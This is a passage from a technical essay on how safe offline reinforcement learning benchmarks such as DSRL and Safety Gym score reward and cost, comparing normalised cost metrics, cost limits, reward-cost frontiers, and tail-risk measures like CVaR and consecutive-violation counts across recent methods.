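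For an algorithm that responds to the limit, a reader can't work backwards from the average in this way. An average of 0.9 could come from scores of 0.9 at every limit, or from 2.7 at the strictest and 0 at the other two. Since costs are never negative, an average of a third or less means the algorithm kept to all three limits on average, and an average above 1 means it broke at least one. Many of the scores in DSRL's table lie between those values, where a reader can't tell from the average whether the algorithm broke a limit.

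Liu and colleagues compare their approach to the area under a curve, a common way to summarise a classifier's performance across many thresholds. The comparison is reasonable for ranking algorithms over a range of limits, but an area under a curve has no pass mark. DSRL applies its pass mark of 1 to the average, which doesn't show a user who needs a limit of 20 whether the robot passes at 20. Reporting the three scores separately, alongside the published average, would show this.

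### Safety Gym's violation score

The 2019 Safety Gym paper used a different set of scores, one of which avoids this problem. Ray and colleagues compared every algorithm with PPO, a standard online algorithm that they trained on reward alone. Their normalised return is the agent's average reward return divided by PPO's in the same environment, so a score of 1 means the agent earns as much reward as one that ignores safety. If the reckless driver with its 20 goals were the PPO agent, the careful driver would score 14/20 = 0.70, compared with 0.56 under DSRL's formula.

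Their cost score counts only the cost above the limit. With C_PPO for the average cost return of the PPO agent, the normalised violation is

$$\frac{\max(0,\ C_\pi-\kappa)}{\max(10^{-6},\ C_{\text{PPO}}-\kappa)}.$$

The numerator is the agent's excess over the limit, set to 0 if the agent is below the limit. The denominator is PPO's excess, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero if PPO satisfies the limit. A score of 0.5 means that the agent exceeded the limit by half as much as PPO, which is trained without regard for safety. Ray and colleagues set κ to 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps.

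They calculated this score for each training run before averaging over seeds and environments, which keeps one run's unused allowance from cancelling another's excess. Suppose the limit is 20 hazard steps, and two seeds of the same algorithm produce one robot that averages 0 and another that averages 30. DSRL's scores are 0 and 1.5, and their average of 0.75 is below the limit of 1 even though the second robot exceeds it. With clipping, the first robot's excess is 0 and the second's is 10. If PPO averages 60 hazard steps, 40 over the limit, the normalised violations are 0 and 10/40 = 0.25, and their average of 0.125 still shows a violation.

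Clipping would also show that a limit was exceeded in DSRL's protocol. The robot with 30 hazard steps has an excess of 10 at the limit of 20 and none at 40 or 80, so its average excess is above zero. But clipping wouldn't reveal differences between episodes of one policy. If the 0 and the 30 came from two episodes of the same robot, Ray and colleagues would average them to 15 and find no violation.

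The clipped score also has a drawback, because chance can only push it upwards. Suppose an algorithm's long-run cost is exactly at the limit of 20, and its test averages for two seeds are 18 and 22. DSRL's score is 1, which is correct, but the average excess is 1 step, which looks like a small violation. Ray and colleagues allow for this by asking for an average violation of zero "or within noise of zero". Their two Lagrangian algorithms had average violations of 0.026 and 0.018, and they concluded that these methods more or less reliably enforce the limit. That judgment is sensible, but a table that marks safe algorithms in bold needs a more precise rule. One way to supply it would be to report how many runs exceeded the limit, next to the average.

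### Cost during training

Ray and colleagues' remaining score, the cost rate, concerns the training period. It is the sum of all costs that the agent incurs during training, divided by the total number of steps it takes:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total training steps}}.$$

Dividing the cost rate ρ by PPO's cost rate normalises it. If episodes last T steps, the average training episode stays within the cost limit κ when ρT ≤ κ. With the limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the cost rate must be at most 0.025.

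They call the choice of cost rate potentially controversial and defend it on several grounds. A lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened. Unlike a total, a rate allows some comparison between training runs of different lengths. It also counts all costs, not just those above the limit. They concede that it can hide instability, since a robot that alternates between 0 and 40 hazard steps per episode has the same cost rate as one with a steady 20.

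This score has no use in offline learning, where both totals would be zero. DSRL leaves it out, so its two scores measure only the finished policy. They don't include the unsafe cost that exploration incurred when the data was recorded.

### The limits in later papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use DSRL's datasets and usually its formulas, but their cost limits differ. Bai and colleagues closely follow the original protocol to test RCDT, which extends CDT with an automatically adjusted penalty on cost and extra weight on good, safe episodes. They use the same three limits per suite and average the scores, but run RCDT with five seeds instead of three.

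Chemingui and colleagues report their main results on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks at a single limit of 5, half the strictest limit Liu and colleagues used for this suite. They argue that earlier work has neglected small limits, and that these matter most where safety is critical, as in the control of industrial processes or energy systems. They tested all the competing methods at the same limit, so comparisons within their table are fair in this respect. Using one limit also avoids averaging over several, which could hide a failure at one of them.

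The cost limit for FOCAL, another recent method, is 10 or 5 depending on the suite. EpiFlow's limit is 10 and is used only for reporting, so replacing it with 20 would halve all of EpiFlow's cost scores without changing its actions. FISOR, an earlier method that appears in many comparisons, raises a similar issue because Chemingui and colleagues describe it as minimising cost directly rather than aiming for a given limit.

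COptiDICE's scores show how much the choice of limits can matter. Liu et al. and Chemingui et al. both tested it on the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. The table lists four of these tasks, with the average number of unsafe steps calculated from each score. For Liu et al.'s scores, the calculation assumes that COptiDICE's cost was the same at all three limits.

| Task | Reward, Liu and colleagues | Reward, Chemingui and colleagues | Cost averaged over limits of 10, 20 and 40 | Unsafe steps | Cost at a limit of 5 | Unsafe steps |
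|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run, ant | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 16 | 3.26 | 16 |
| Circle, car | 0.49 | 0.49 | 3.14 | 54 | 10.82 | 54 |
| Circle, drone | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.02 | 17 | 3.68 | 18 |
| Circle, ant | 0.17 | 0.18 | 5.04 | 86 | 17.40 | 87 |

The cost scores differ by a factor of about 3.5, but the rewards and the unsafe steps are almost identical. COptiDICE seems to have produced much the same behaviour whatever limit it was given. On three of the other tasks the step counts differ by up to about a tenth, and on the last both costs are zero. For the ant in the Run task, this behaviour is labelled safe in one paper, but its cost is more than three times the limit in the other. Its roughly 16 unsafe steps also exceed the strictest of the three limits behind the safe label.

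### Which results are comparable

Cost scores from two papers are comparable when they come from the same task, use the same limits, and combine results in the same way. A reader can therefore compare Bai and colleagues' cost for a single task with Liu and colleagues', but can't compare either with Chemingui and colleagues' main results.

When a paper gives the cost score at a single limit, multiplying the score by that limit gives the average number of unsafe steps. These averages can be used to compare behaviour across papers with different limits, as long as the task and episode length are the same. But neither the averages nor the reward scores are a fair basis for ranking algorithms tested at different limits, even though the reward scale stays fixed. A method that responds to its limit will produce a more cautious policy at 5 than at 40, and it will usually give up some reward. On the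 Run task with a ball, for example, O3SRL's normalised reward was 0.25 at a limit of 5 and 0.53 at a limit of 40.

Averages over a whole suite need more care, because papers include different tasks. BC-All has an average cost of 2.30 on Safety-Gymnasium in the DSRL preprint, 3.03 in the journal version and 3.40 in Bai and colleagues' paper, although its cost on any given task is the same in every paper that includes that task. The preprint's main table covers 15 of the suite's tasks and the journal version covers all 21, while Bai and colleagues leave out the four Button tasks. On the driving tasks, the selection even changes whether BC-Safe counts as safe. Its average cost is 1.2 over the three tasks in the preprint's table and 0.58 over all nine in the journal version, because one task with a cost of 3.25 makes up a third of the first average but only a ninth of the second.

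A method's scores can also change when researchers retrain it instead of reusing published results. Bai and colleagues took some baseline scores from earlier publications but retrained CDT with the DSRL team's code and recommended settings. CDT's safe label differs on six of the 25 Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks that both papers cover. For example, with the simplest robot, its cost went from 1.12 to 0.78 on the easier Goal task and from 0.48 to 1.11 on the easier Push task. Both papers used the same limits, so the differences must have another cause, such as the seeds, training details or the small number of test episodes.

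## Reading the trade-off between reward and cost

Even with comparable scores, it isn't always clear which of two policies is better, because one may earn more reward while the other incurs less cost. For such cases in DSRL, Liu and colleagues propose judging an algorithm by four criteria, in order of importance: whether it keeps to the safety limit, how much reward it earns within that limit, how well it handles situations missing from its data, and how robust it is to outliers in the data. Their main results table uses the first two, greying out every algorithm whose average cost is over the limit and highlighting the highest reward among the rest. The tables for the newer methods below follow the same scheme.

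### Dominance and the frontier

Some policies can be compared without a rule for trading reward against cost. One policy dominates another if it earns at least as much reward at no greater cost, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. Suppose we add a hesitant driver to the running example, who reaches 12 goals with 25 hazard steps per episode. The careful driver, with 14 goals and 15 hazard steps, dominates the hesitant driver, who therefore isn't the best choice under any cost limit. The parked, careful and reckless drivers don't dominate one another.

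The policies that no other available policy dominates form the reward-cost frontier. Writing R(π) and C(π) for a policy's average reward and cost returns, the frontier gives the best reward available at each limit:

$$F(\kappa)=\max_{\pi:\,C(\pi)\le\kappa} R(\pi).$$

F never falls as the cost limit κ rises, because every policy that meets a strict limit also meets a more lenient one. For the drivers above, F is 14 at κ = 20 and jumps to 20 at κ = 60.

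A designer can fill the gap between the two drivers by picking one at random before each episode. Chemingui and colleagues state the constrained problem as a search over such mixtures of policies. If the designer picks the reckless driver with probability 1/9 and the careful driver otherwise, the mixture averages exactly 20 hazard steps and about 14.7 goals. It therefore ranks above the careful driver at κ = 20, even though it uses the reckless driver in one of every nine episodes on average.

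### The price of the limit

Once mixtures are allowed, the frontier in the example consists of straight lines. Between the parked and careful drivers it rises by 14/15, or about 0.93 goals per hazard step. Between the careful and reckless drivers it rises by 6/45, or about 0.13. These are the same two numbers that bounded the workable fixed penalties in the example at the start. The Lagrangian is

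$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(C(\pi)-\kappa\bigr),$$

and at the solution the multiplier λ equals the slope of the frontier at κ. It is the reward gained per unit of extra permitted cost. At κ = 20 the multiplier is 0.13, so raising the limit to 21 would gain 0.13 goals. Above κ = 60 it is 0, because no driver earns more than the reckless one.

The solution also satisfies a condition known as complementary slackness:

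$$\lambda^*\,\bigl(C(\pi^*)-\kappa\bigr)=0.$$

Either the best policy reaches the cost limit, or the limit's Lagrange multiplier is zero and allowing more cost would not increase reward. So wherever safety and reward conflict, the best policy has a normalised cost of exactly 1. A good algorithm should produce a normalised cost close to that, such as 0.98, while 0.30 may mean that it missed reward it could have collected within the limit. This interpretation holds only if cost below the limit does no harm.

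The automatic penalties in Lagrangian methods follow the same logic. In RCDT, Bai and colleagues update the penalty after each batch of data by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\beta(\hat C-\kappa)\bigr),$$

where β is a step size and Ĉ is the estimated cost of the current policy. The penalty stops moving only when the estimated cost equals κ or when λ is 0 and the estimate is no higher than κ. The result is therefore only as good as the cost estimate.

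O3SRL avoids estimating the cost of each intermediate policy. In the main experiments, it repeatedly chooses among five values of the multiplier λ between 0 and 5. Chemingui and colleagues justify the bounded range partly by claiming that if the right multiplier is positive, the same solution is also optimal at λ = 1. The drivers are a counterexample. At λ = 1, leaving out the constant λκ, the parked robot scores 0, while the mixture that is best at κ = 20 scores 14.7 − 20 = −5.3. The range therefore has to contain the right multiplier or come close to it.

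They also ran O3SRL at three limits on four tasks, which gives a rough measured frontier once the cost scores are converted back into unsafe steps:

| Task | Limit 5: reward, steps | Limit 20: reward, steps | Limit 40: reward, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run, ball | 0.25, 0 | 0.26, 1.2 | 0.53, 28.4 |
| Run, drone | 0.32, 3.4 | 0.38, 8.2 | 0.38, 17.6 |
| Circle, ball | 0.62, 0.3 | 0.69, 11.6 | 0.76, 25.6 |
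| Circle, drone | 0.49, 1.2 | 0.53, 7.2 | 0.65, 34.0 |

On the two Circle tasks, each extra unsafe step adds about 0.005 to the normalised reward, slightly more when there are few unsafe steps and slightly less when there are many. For the drone in the Run task, the policy trained for a limit of 40 takes twice as many unsafe steps as the one trained for a limit of 20 and earns no more reward, so the latter dominates.

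The ball's results in the Run task show how far a measured point can lie below the true frontier. At a limit of 20, O3SRL took only about one of the 20 unsafe steps it was permitted. Using the policy for a limit of 40 in 70% of episodes and the policy for a limit of 5 in the rest would average about 20 unsafe steps and raise the reward from 0.26 to about 0.45.

### One row of the benchmark table

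The ranking rule has a sharp edge, which is easy to see in DSRL's results for PointGoal1, the easier Goal task with the simplest robot. The last column keeps each algorithm's behaviour fixed and tightens all three limits by 10%, which divides every cost score by 0.9:

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | Cost with limits 10% tighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| BC-Safe | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
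| BC-All | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| CDT | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.74 | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| COptiDICE | 0.49 | 1.66 | 1.84 |

The rule excludes CDT, BEAR-Lag and COptiDICE because they exceed the cost limit. Of the remaining methods, BCQ-Lag has the highest reward at 0.71, followed by BC-All, CPQ and BC-Safe. The tighter limits also exclude BCQ-Lag and BC-All, which leaves CPQ with the highest reward at 0.57.

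A much smaller change is enough to move BCQ-Lag out of first place. If the limits were 3% tighter, its cost would be 1.01 and BC-All would win, although BC-All does not account for cost. If they were more than 5% tighter, CPQ would win, and if they were 18% looser, BEAR-Lag would. BCQ-Lag's cost has a standard deviation of 0.46, more than 20 times its 0.02 margin below the limit.

This exercise is unfair to BCQ-Lag in one respect, because researchers retrain it for each limit, and retraining might have made it more cautious. But it shows that calling one algorithm "best" means little when several score close to 1.

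Dominance is more stable because changing the cost limit rescales all costs by the same factor. On this task, BCQ-Lag dominates CDT and COptiDICE, and CPQ dominates BC-Safe. CPQ, BC-All, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag remain undominated. If mixtures are allowed, BC-All is also dominated, because a random choice between CPQ and BCQ-Lag could match its cost of 0.95 and earn a reward of about 0.70. Many users would prefer CPQ to BCQ-Lag because it has roughly a third of the cost and four fifths of the reward, but the rule does not account for this.

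### The 2024 baseline

The averages in the journal version of the DSRL paper are the usual historical baseline. Each cell gives reward, then cost:

| Algorithm | Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 | 7 of 38 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 | 31 of 38 |
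| CDT | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 | 21 of 38 |
| CPQ | 0.27, 2.79 | 0.33, 1.12 | −0.06, 0.06 | 20 of 38 |

BC-Safe is the only one of the benchmark's seven algorithms with an average cost below 1 in every suite. CDT earns more reward than BC-Safe in all three suites but narrowly exceeds that cost limit in two of them. CDT also does better than BC-All on both reward and cost in every suite, so copying the whole dataset is not an efficient trade-off between the two.

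BC-Safe, which simply copies safe episodes, was a stronger competitor to CDT in 2024 than the summary by Liu and colleagues suggests. They write that CDT outperforms BC-Safe on most tasks, and CDT does earn more reward on 35 of the 38. The result is much closer under the ranking rule, with CDT winning on 18 tasks and BC-Safe on 15. They tie on one task, and both exceed the limit on the other four.

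CPQ stays within the cost limit on 20 tasks, but this is less impressive because its reward score is zero or negative on 12 of them, meaning it earned no more than the lowest-reward episode recorded for the task. These 12 include all nine driving tasks. The most extreme case is AntVelocity, where a four-legged robot should run forward under a speed limit. CPQ and BEAR-Lag both have a cost of 0 and a reward of −1.01 there, so their returns fall below the lowest recorded return by slightly more than the gap between the lowest and highest recorded returns.

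DSRL's table prints the results for CPQ and BEAR-Lag in bold as safe, just like BC-Safe's, which has a reward of 0.98 and a cost of 0.29. The label is correct, but a robot that stayed parked could also earn it. The rule places CPQ and BEAR-Lag last among the safe algorithms on this task, but still above BCQ-Lag, which it rejects for a cost of 4.15. A paper that counts safe tasks without reporting reward therefore counts such failures as successes.

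A single task can also skew a suite's average cost, because reward scores rarely go far above 1 but cost scores have no such limit. On HalfCheetahVelocity, a running task with a two-legged robot, BCQ-Lag's cost was 18.21. This task contributes 26% of its total cost over the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and raises its average from 2.55 to 3.29, the highest of all seven algorithms. If the task is excluded for every algorithm, CPQ has the highest average cost and BCQ-Lag falls to third.

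The outlier is a real failure and belongs in the results. But BCQ-Lag's median cost over these tasks is 2.13, and it stayed within the limit on six of them, so the average of 3.29, more than three times the limit, overstates its typical cost. Reporting the median and the number of tasks over the limit alongside the average would make it much easier to interpret.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods are much better at staying within the limit, according to their own papers. The most extensive results are in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026), which introduces BCRL (Budget-Conditioned Reachability RL). BCRL first ignores the reward and learns from the data the lowest future cost that any policy could achieve after each action. An action is admissible if this minimum fits within the remaining budget. An ordinary offline algorithm then learns to maximise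 reward from recorded steps that BCRL has paired with budgets large enough to make them admissible. Unlike BC-Safe, BCRL keeps every episode.

Subtracting each cost from the budget, as CDT does, works when the simulator is fully predictable but can fail when chance plays a part. Suppose the robot has a budget of 12 and takes an action with no immediate cost. Afterwards, the lowest achievable future cost will be 4 with good luck or 16 with bad luck, each with probability one half. The average is 10, so the action is admissible. After bad luck, however, a budget of 12 leaves the robot without a single admissible action. Leaving out discounting, BCRL instead sets the new budget to

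$$\delta'=V(s')+\delta-Q(s,a),$$

where δ is the old budget, V(s′) the lowest achievable cost from the new state and Q(s, a) the lowest expected cost after the action. The new budget is 4 + 12 − 10 = 6 after good luck and 16 + 12 − 10 = 18 after bad luck, which averages 12. The robot always has an admissible action, and Brahmanage and Kumar prove that the expected cost stays within the original limit. An unlucky episode can exceed that limit, however. The proof also assumes exact values for Q and V, which a learner can only estimate, and the trained policy follows the restriction because its training data do, without a check on each action.

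At DSRL's three limits per suite, BCRL's average cost was below 1 on all 38 tasks. FOCAL, from Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, takes a stricter approach. It estimates whether some policy could avoid every future violation from a given state. In states where that is possible it learns to earn more reward, and elsewhere it learns to reduce violations. FISOR divides the states in the same way but generates its actions with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in several steps. The cells again give reward, then cost:

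| Method | Limits | Tasks within the limit | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCRL | 20, 40, 80 (Safety-Gymnasium); 10, 20, 40 (others) | 38 of 38 | 0.38, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.69, 0.81 |
| FOCAL | 10 (Safety-Gymnasium); 5 (others) | 26 of 26 | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.70 |
| FISOR, in FOCAL's paper | As for FOCAL | 26 of 26 | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.25 |
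| O3SRL, main results | 5 | 8 of 8 | – | 0.51, 0.16 | – |

O3SRL's main results cover only Bullet-Safety-Gym, and its averages are calculated from the eight task scores. FOCAL and FISOR ran on only nine of the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. BCRL's row isn't comparable with the others because the limits differ.

Brahmanage and Kumar claim that BCRL has the highest average performance in all three suites, which holds only if methods over the cost limit are excluded. CDT earns more reward in Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym, at average costs of 1.06 and 1.04. Among the methods in their main table with average costs below 1, BCRL leads CAPS, which switches between pre-trained policies according to the budget, by only 0.02 in Safety-Gymnasium and 0.01 in Bullet-Safety-Gym. BCRL's lead is large on the driving tasks, where it scores 0.69 against CDT's 0.42.

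BCRL meets the cost limit on all 38 tasks, but its reward is negative on two of the Button tasks. On six tasks its cost is above 0.9, so the same behaviour would fail if the limits were 10% tighter. The ranking rule does not penalise this, because it encourages algorithms to use up their budget. On PointGoal1, CPQ's 2024 scores are better than BCRL's on both measures, with a reward of 0.57 against 0.56 and a cost of 0.35 against 0.70. The BCRL paper's main table leaves out CPQ because it compares only methods that can adapt to a new budget without retraining, and the paper covers the others in an appendix.

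FOCAL earned the highest safe reward on nine of its 26 tasks and tied for it on two others. On the driving tasks, FISOR averaged slightly more reward than FOCAL and about a third of the unsafe cost. Neither score measures speed, but Keswani and colleagues report that 1,000 steps of a running task took 1.43 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 seconds with FISOR.

In the comparison by Chemingui and colleagues, O3SRL was the only method to stay within the cost limit on all eight tasks, and it had the highest safe reward on two. They write that it ranks second on the other six, but in their table it is third on the Run task with a car, behind CDT and CAPS. On the Run task with a drone, CDT had both a higher reward than O3SRL (0.58 versus 0.32) and a lower cost (0.07 versus 0.68). Five of the nine methods had the highest safe reward on at least one task.

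FOCAL and O3SRL share eight tasks and a cost limit of 5, so their scores can be compared. FOCAL earned more reward on six of the eight, and its average reward is 0.03 higher at almost the same cost. This lead isn't good evidence that FOCAL is the better algorithm, because the same baseline can be unsafe in one paper and safe in the other at the same limit. FISOR exceeds the limit on two of these tasks in O3SRL's paper and on none in FOCAL's. On the Run task with a drone, its cost is 2.52 in O3SRL's paper and 0.55 in FOCAL's. CDT also switches between safe and unsafe on two tasks.

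Bai and colleagues claim that RCDT achieves consistently better trade-offs than representative earlier methods, with one trained model covering all three of DSRL's limits in each suite. They are more cautious about what a user can get by asking for high reward and low cost, and they give theoretical reasons for this caution.

### Task, data or algorithm

A plot of several algorithms' scores often looks like a frontier, with higher reward at higher unsafe cost. This may be because the task forces a choice between reward and safety, because the dataset lacks episodes that combine high reward with low cost, or because the algorithms fail to find a good policy that the data would support.

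An apparent trade-off between reward and cost need not come from the task. In HalfCheetahVelocity, CDT earned a reward of 1.00 at a cost of 0.01, so a robot can earn almost all of the reward while keeping to the speed limit. BC-All and BCQ-Lag earned similar rewards (0.97 and 1.05) at much higher costs (13.10 and 18.21), and their results alone could suggest that fast running requires speeding.

The two cloning baselines use the same learning method on different episodes, so comparing them shows the effect of the data. Removing the unsafe episodes cuts the average cost in Safety-Gymnasium from 3.03 to 0.75 and the reward from 0.46 to 0.34. Liu and colleagues attribute this trade-off largely to the dataset, which is right for cloning, because a cloned policy can hardly do anything that isn't in its examples. Their experiments with filtered datasets also support this explanation.

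For methods like CDT, Bai and colleagues derive a bound on the effect of missing data. A user requests a certain reward and cost. Let α be the smallest chance, over all starting states, that the recorded behaviour produces exactly this pair, and let ε be the largest chance that a single step departs from a fixed rule. With H steps per episode and a constant K, an ideal model trained on unlimited data misses the requested reward by at most

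$$K\,\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

The term in brackets is 12 if one recorded episode in ten has the requested combination, and 1,002 if only one in a thousand does. When ε is zero the bound is also zero, so even a rare combination is achievable in a fully predictable simulator, provided that the data contain it. Performance suffers when rare combinations and random events occur together, which fits CDT's poor results on the Goal and Button tasks.

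The bound is less useful for safety than for reward. As stated, the cost version limits how far the actual cost can fall below the requested cost, but a safety guarantee needs to limit how far the actual cost can rise above it. Bai and colleagues treat the inequality as a bound on the mismatch in general. The same reasoning probably works in both directions, but the printed inequality covers only one.

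The driving tasks give the clearest evidence that the algorithm matters. On the same tasks and datasets, and at the same cost limits, CDT and BCRL have nearly the same average cost (0.80 and 0.81), but BCRL earns a reward of 0.69 and CDT earns 0.42. The data therefore supported a much higher reward at about the same cost than CDT achieved, though a reader in 2024 could have taken 0.42 as roughly the most that safe driving in MetaDrive could earn.

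In Safety-Gymnasium, the newer methods have gained much less. BCRL's reward is 0.04 higher than BC-Safe's, and its cost is lower. This may mean the tasks or datasets leave little room for improvement, or that nobody has yet found the right algorithm. DSRL results can't show which explanation is right because nobody knows the benchmark's true reward-cost frontiers.

Researchers can calculate the frontier if the problem is small enough. Brahmanage and Kumar built a grid world with known rules and found the best possible policy by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints. BCRL matched this policy when moves always succeeded and earned slightly less reward when moves sometimes went wrong. Since the calculation uses the rules instead of a dataset, any gap must come from the data or the algorithm. A robot with continuous movements is too complex for such a calculation,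 so for DSRL the best published policies give only a lower bound on the frontier.

### One limit or the whole frontier

Ranking algorithms at a single limit is useful to someone who already has a limit. A warehouse operator who can tolerate 20 hazard steps per episode has no use for an algorithm's excellent results at 80. The main reason to summarise the whole frontier instead is that a benchmark's makers don't know their readers' limits, and a small change in the limit can change which algorithm ranks first, as the PointGoal1 example shows.

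Hypervolume, a common measure in optimisation with several goals, does this with a single number. With one reward and one cost it is an area. Given a baseline reward r₀ and a largest relevant cost k,

$$\text{hypervolume}=\int_0^{k}\bigl(F(\kappa)-r_0\bigr)\,d\kappa,$$

where F now includes only the policies that the algorithm produced and equals r₀ wherever none of them meets the limit. The result is the average gain over the baseline across all limits from 0 to k, multiplied by k. It has no sharp edge at any one limit, and a parked robot adds nothing to it.

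However, the ranking can now depend on the choice of k, just as it could depend on the choice of limit. Suppose one algorithm produces only the careful driver and another only the reckless one, with a baseline of 0 goals. With k = 80, the careful driver's area is 14 × 65 = 910 and the reckless driver's is 20 × 20 = 400. The reckless driver's area is larger once k exceeds 165. Hypervolume also gives every limit in the range equal weight, so results at limits that nobody would accept can decide the ranking.

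It measures something different from the constrained problem, too. If k is set to the cost limit on PointGoal1, with a baseline reward of 0, CPQ's area is 0.37 and BCQ-Lag's is 0.01, because BCQ-Lag nearly uses up its budget. The ranking rule prefers BCQ-Lag. If cost below the limit is truly harmless, the rule is right and hypervolume penalises BCQ-Lag for doing what it was told. If every hazard step does some harm, hypervolume is closer to what a user wants. (One published point per algorithm isn't a fair basis for hypervolume anyway, since BCQ-Lag retrained for stricter limits would add more points.)

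A table of reward and cost at several limits, like the one for O3SRL, avoids both problems. Readers can apply the ranking rule at the limit they care about and see where extra cost stops gaining reward. The table takes more space than a single number, and it may not show one method to be best overall. O3SRL also needs a new training run for each limit, whereas CAPS, RCDT and BCRL, like CDT, can change their budget without retraining.

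## What an average cost total leaves out

Suppose two robots do the Goal task in episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost limit of 20. The grazing robot clips the edges of hazard zones, never for more than four steps at a time, and has a cost return of 19 in half its episodes and 20 in the other half. The stalling robot avoids every hazard in 95 episodes out of 100, but in each of the other five it gets stuck inside a zone for 390 steps. Both average 19.5 unsafe steps per episode, which gives each a normalised cost of 0.975, so both are labelled safe.

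| Measure | Grazing robot | Stalling robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost return | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Episodes over the limit | 0% | 5% |
| Average of the worst 5% of episodes | 20 | 390 |
| Longest unbroken violation | 4 steps | 390 steps |
| Episodes with any unsafe step | 100% | 5% |

A limit on the average cost restricts the worst episodes only loosely. Because costs are never negative, the share of episodes with a cost of x or more can't exceed the average divided by x (Markov's inequality). An average of 20 therefore allows 5% of episodes to reach 400 unsafe steps, or 2% to be unsafe at every step.

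### The worst episodes

A chance constraint limits how often an episode may go over:

$$P\bigl(C(\tau)>\kappa\bigr)\le d .$$

With d = 0.01, the grazing robot passes and the stalling robot fails. The designer has to choose a tolerated probability d as well as a limit κ, and the tester has to record each episode's total cost, not only the average. A chance constraint doesn't measure how far the bad episodes exceed the limit. If the stalling robot got stuck for 21 steps instead of 390, its violation rate would still be 5%.

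Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures that severity. It is the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u(C)\,du ,$$

where VaR_u, the value at risk, is the smallest cost that at most a fraction u of episodes exceed. At α = 0.05, CVaR is 20 for the grazing robot and 390 for the stalling robot. The designer must choose α, and a small α needs many episodes, since the worst 5% of 20 test episodes is a single episode.

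*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) gives a shorter definition, the average of all costs at or above VaR_α. This usually gives the same result, but it fails when many episodes have the same cost. Only 5% of the stalling robot's episodes have a cost above 0, so its VaR at 5% is 0. The shorter formula therefore averages all 100 episodes and returns 19.5. Ties at zero are likely for any fairly safe policy, so an evaluator should average the worst episodes directly.

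CVaR can reverse a ranking based on average cost, as results from the same paper show. On the easier Goal task with the simplest robot, policies from CPO, an online algorithm designed to enforce the constraint at each update, averaged 42.6 unsafe steps. Those from SAC-Lag, an online Lagrangian method, averaged 57.1. Over the worst half of the episodes, CPO averaged 85.2 and SAC-Lag 83.0. Since 85.2 is twice 42.6, all of CPO's cost came from half of its episodes, while SAC-Lag's better half still averaged about 31 unsafe steps. The reversal is small and could be chance, since each of the three seeds had only ten test episodes, but the two distributions are clearly different.

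### Long violations

Two episodes can also have the same total and differ in how the violations are spread out. Eckel and colleagues illustrate this with two paths that have similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three. They consider the longer violation more harmful, and propose the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) to measure it during online training. Let D be a batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates, l_τ the length of episode τ, and d_τ its longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. Then

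$$\text{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{d_\tau}{l_\tau},\qquad \text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_D\left[\text{MCC}_D\right].$$

A batch containing the stalling robot's bad episode has an MCC of 390/1,000 = 0.39, whereas the grazing robot's MCC is never above 0.004. Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training. They also combine it with CVaR by averaging only the highest values, the top 10% in their Safety-Gymnasium results.

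They compared five online algorithms, running each with three seeds. Their own test environment, Circle2D, has episodes of 50 steps and a cost limit of 5. The agent earns more reward the closer it gets to a point inside a circular cost region, and harder levels add cutouts in the region where a cautious agent can get stuck. They also used three Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25.

On the hardest Circle2D level, CPO and WCSAC, which constrains the CVaR of the cost, both had a cost rate of 0.11 during training. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely, which the cost rate alone wouldn't have shown. But CPO's finished policy was less safe, averaging 8.28 unsafe steps against a limit of 5, while WCSAC's averaged 0.01.

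An algorithm can even get a low EMCC by ignoring the constraint. On the third of the four Circle2D levels, TRPO-Lag, another online Lagrangian method, learned to drive straight through the cost region. Its final policies averaged nine unsafe steps, both overall and in the worst half of episodes. Nine steps out of 50 is 0.18, which was also its EMCC in the last two thirds of training and the lowest of the five algorithms. Eckel and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend reading EMCC together with the average cost, which in this case stayed above the limit.

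Batch size also affects the score. TRPO-Lag and CPO collected at least ten episodes per batch, and the other algorithms collected only one. The maximum over ten episodes is usually higher than the value for a single episode, even if the behaviour is the same. This makes CPO's low score on Circle2D more convincing, but casts doubt on comparisons where CPO or TRPO-Lag has the higher score.

An offline learner doesn't explore, but a tester could calculate the longest violation from its test episodes if the simulator's cost at each step is saved. This measure suits some kinds of harm better than others. A motor that overheats after ten seconds above its rated load can survive many short overloads but not one long one. For collisions, ten separate one-step impacts are probably worse than one contact that lasts ten steps, even though the single contact has the longer violation.

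### Episodes that end early

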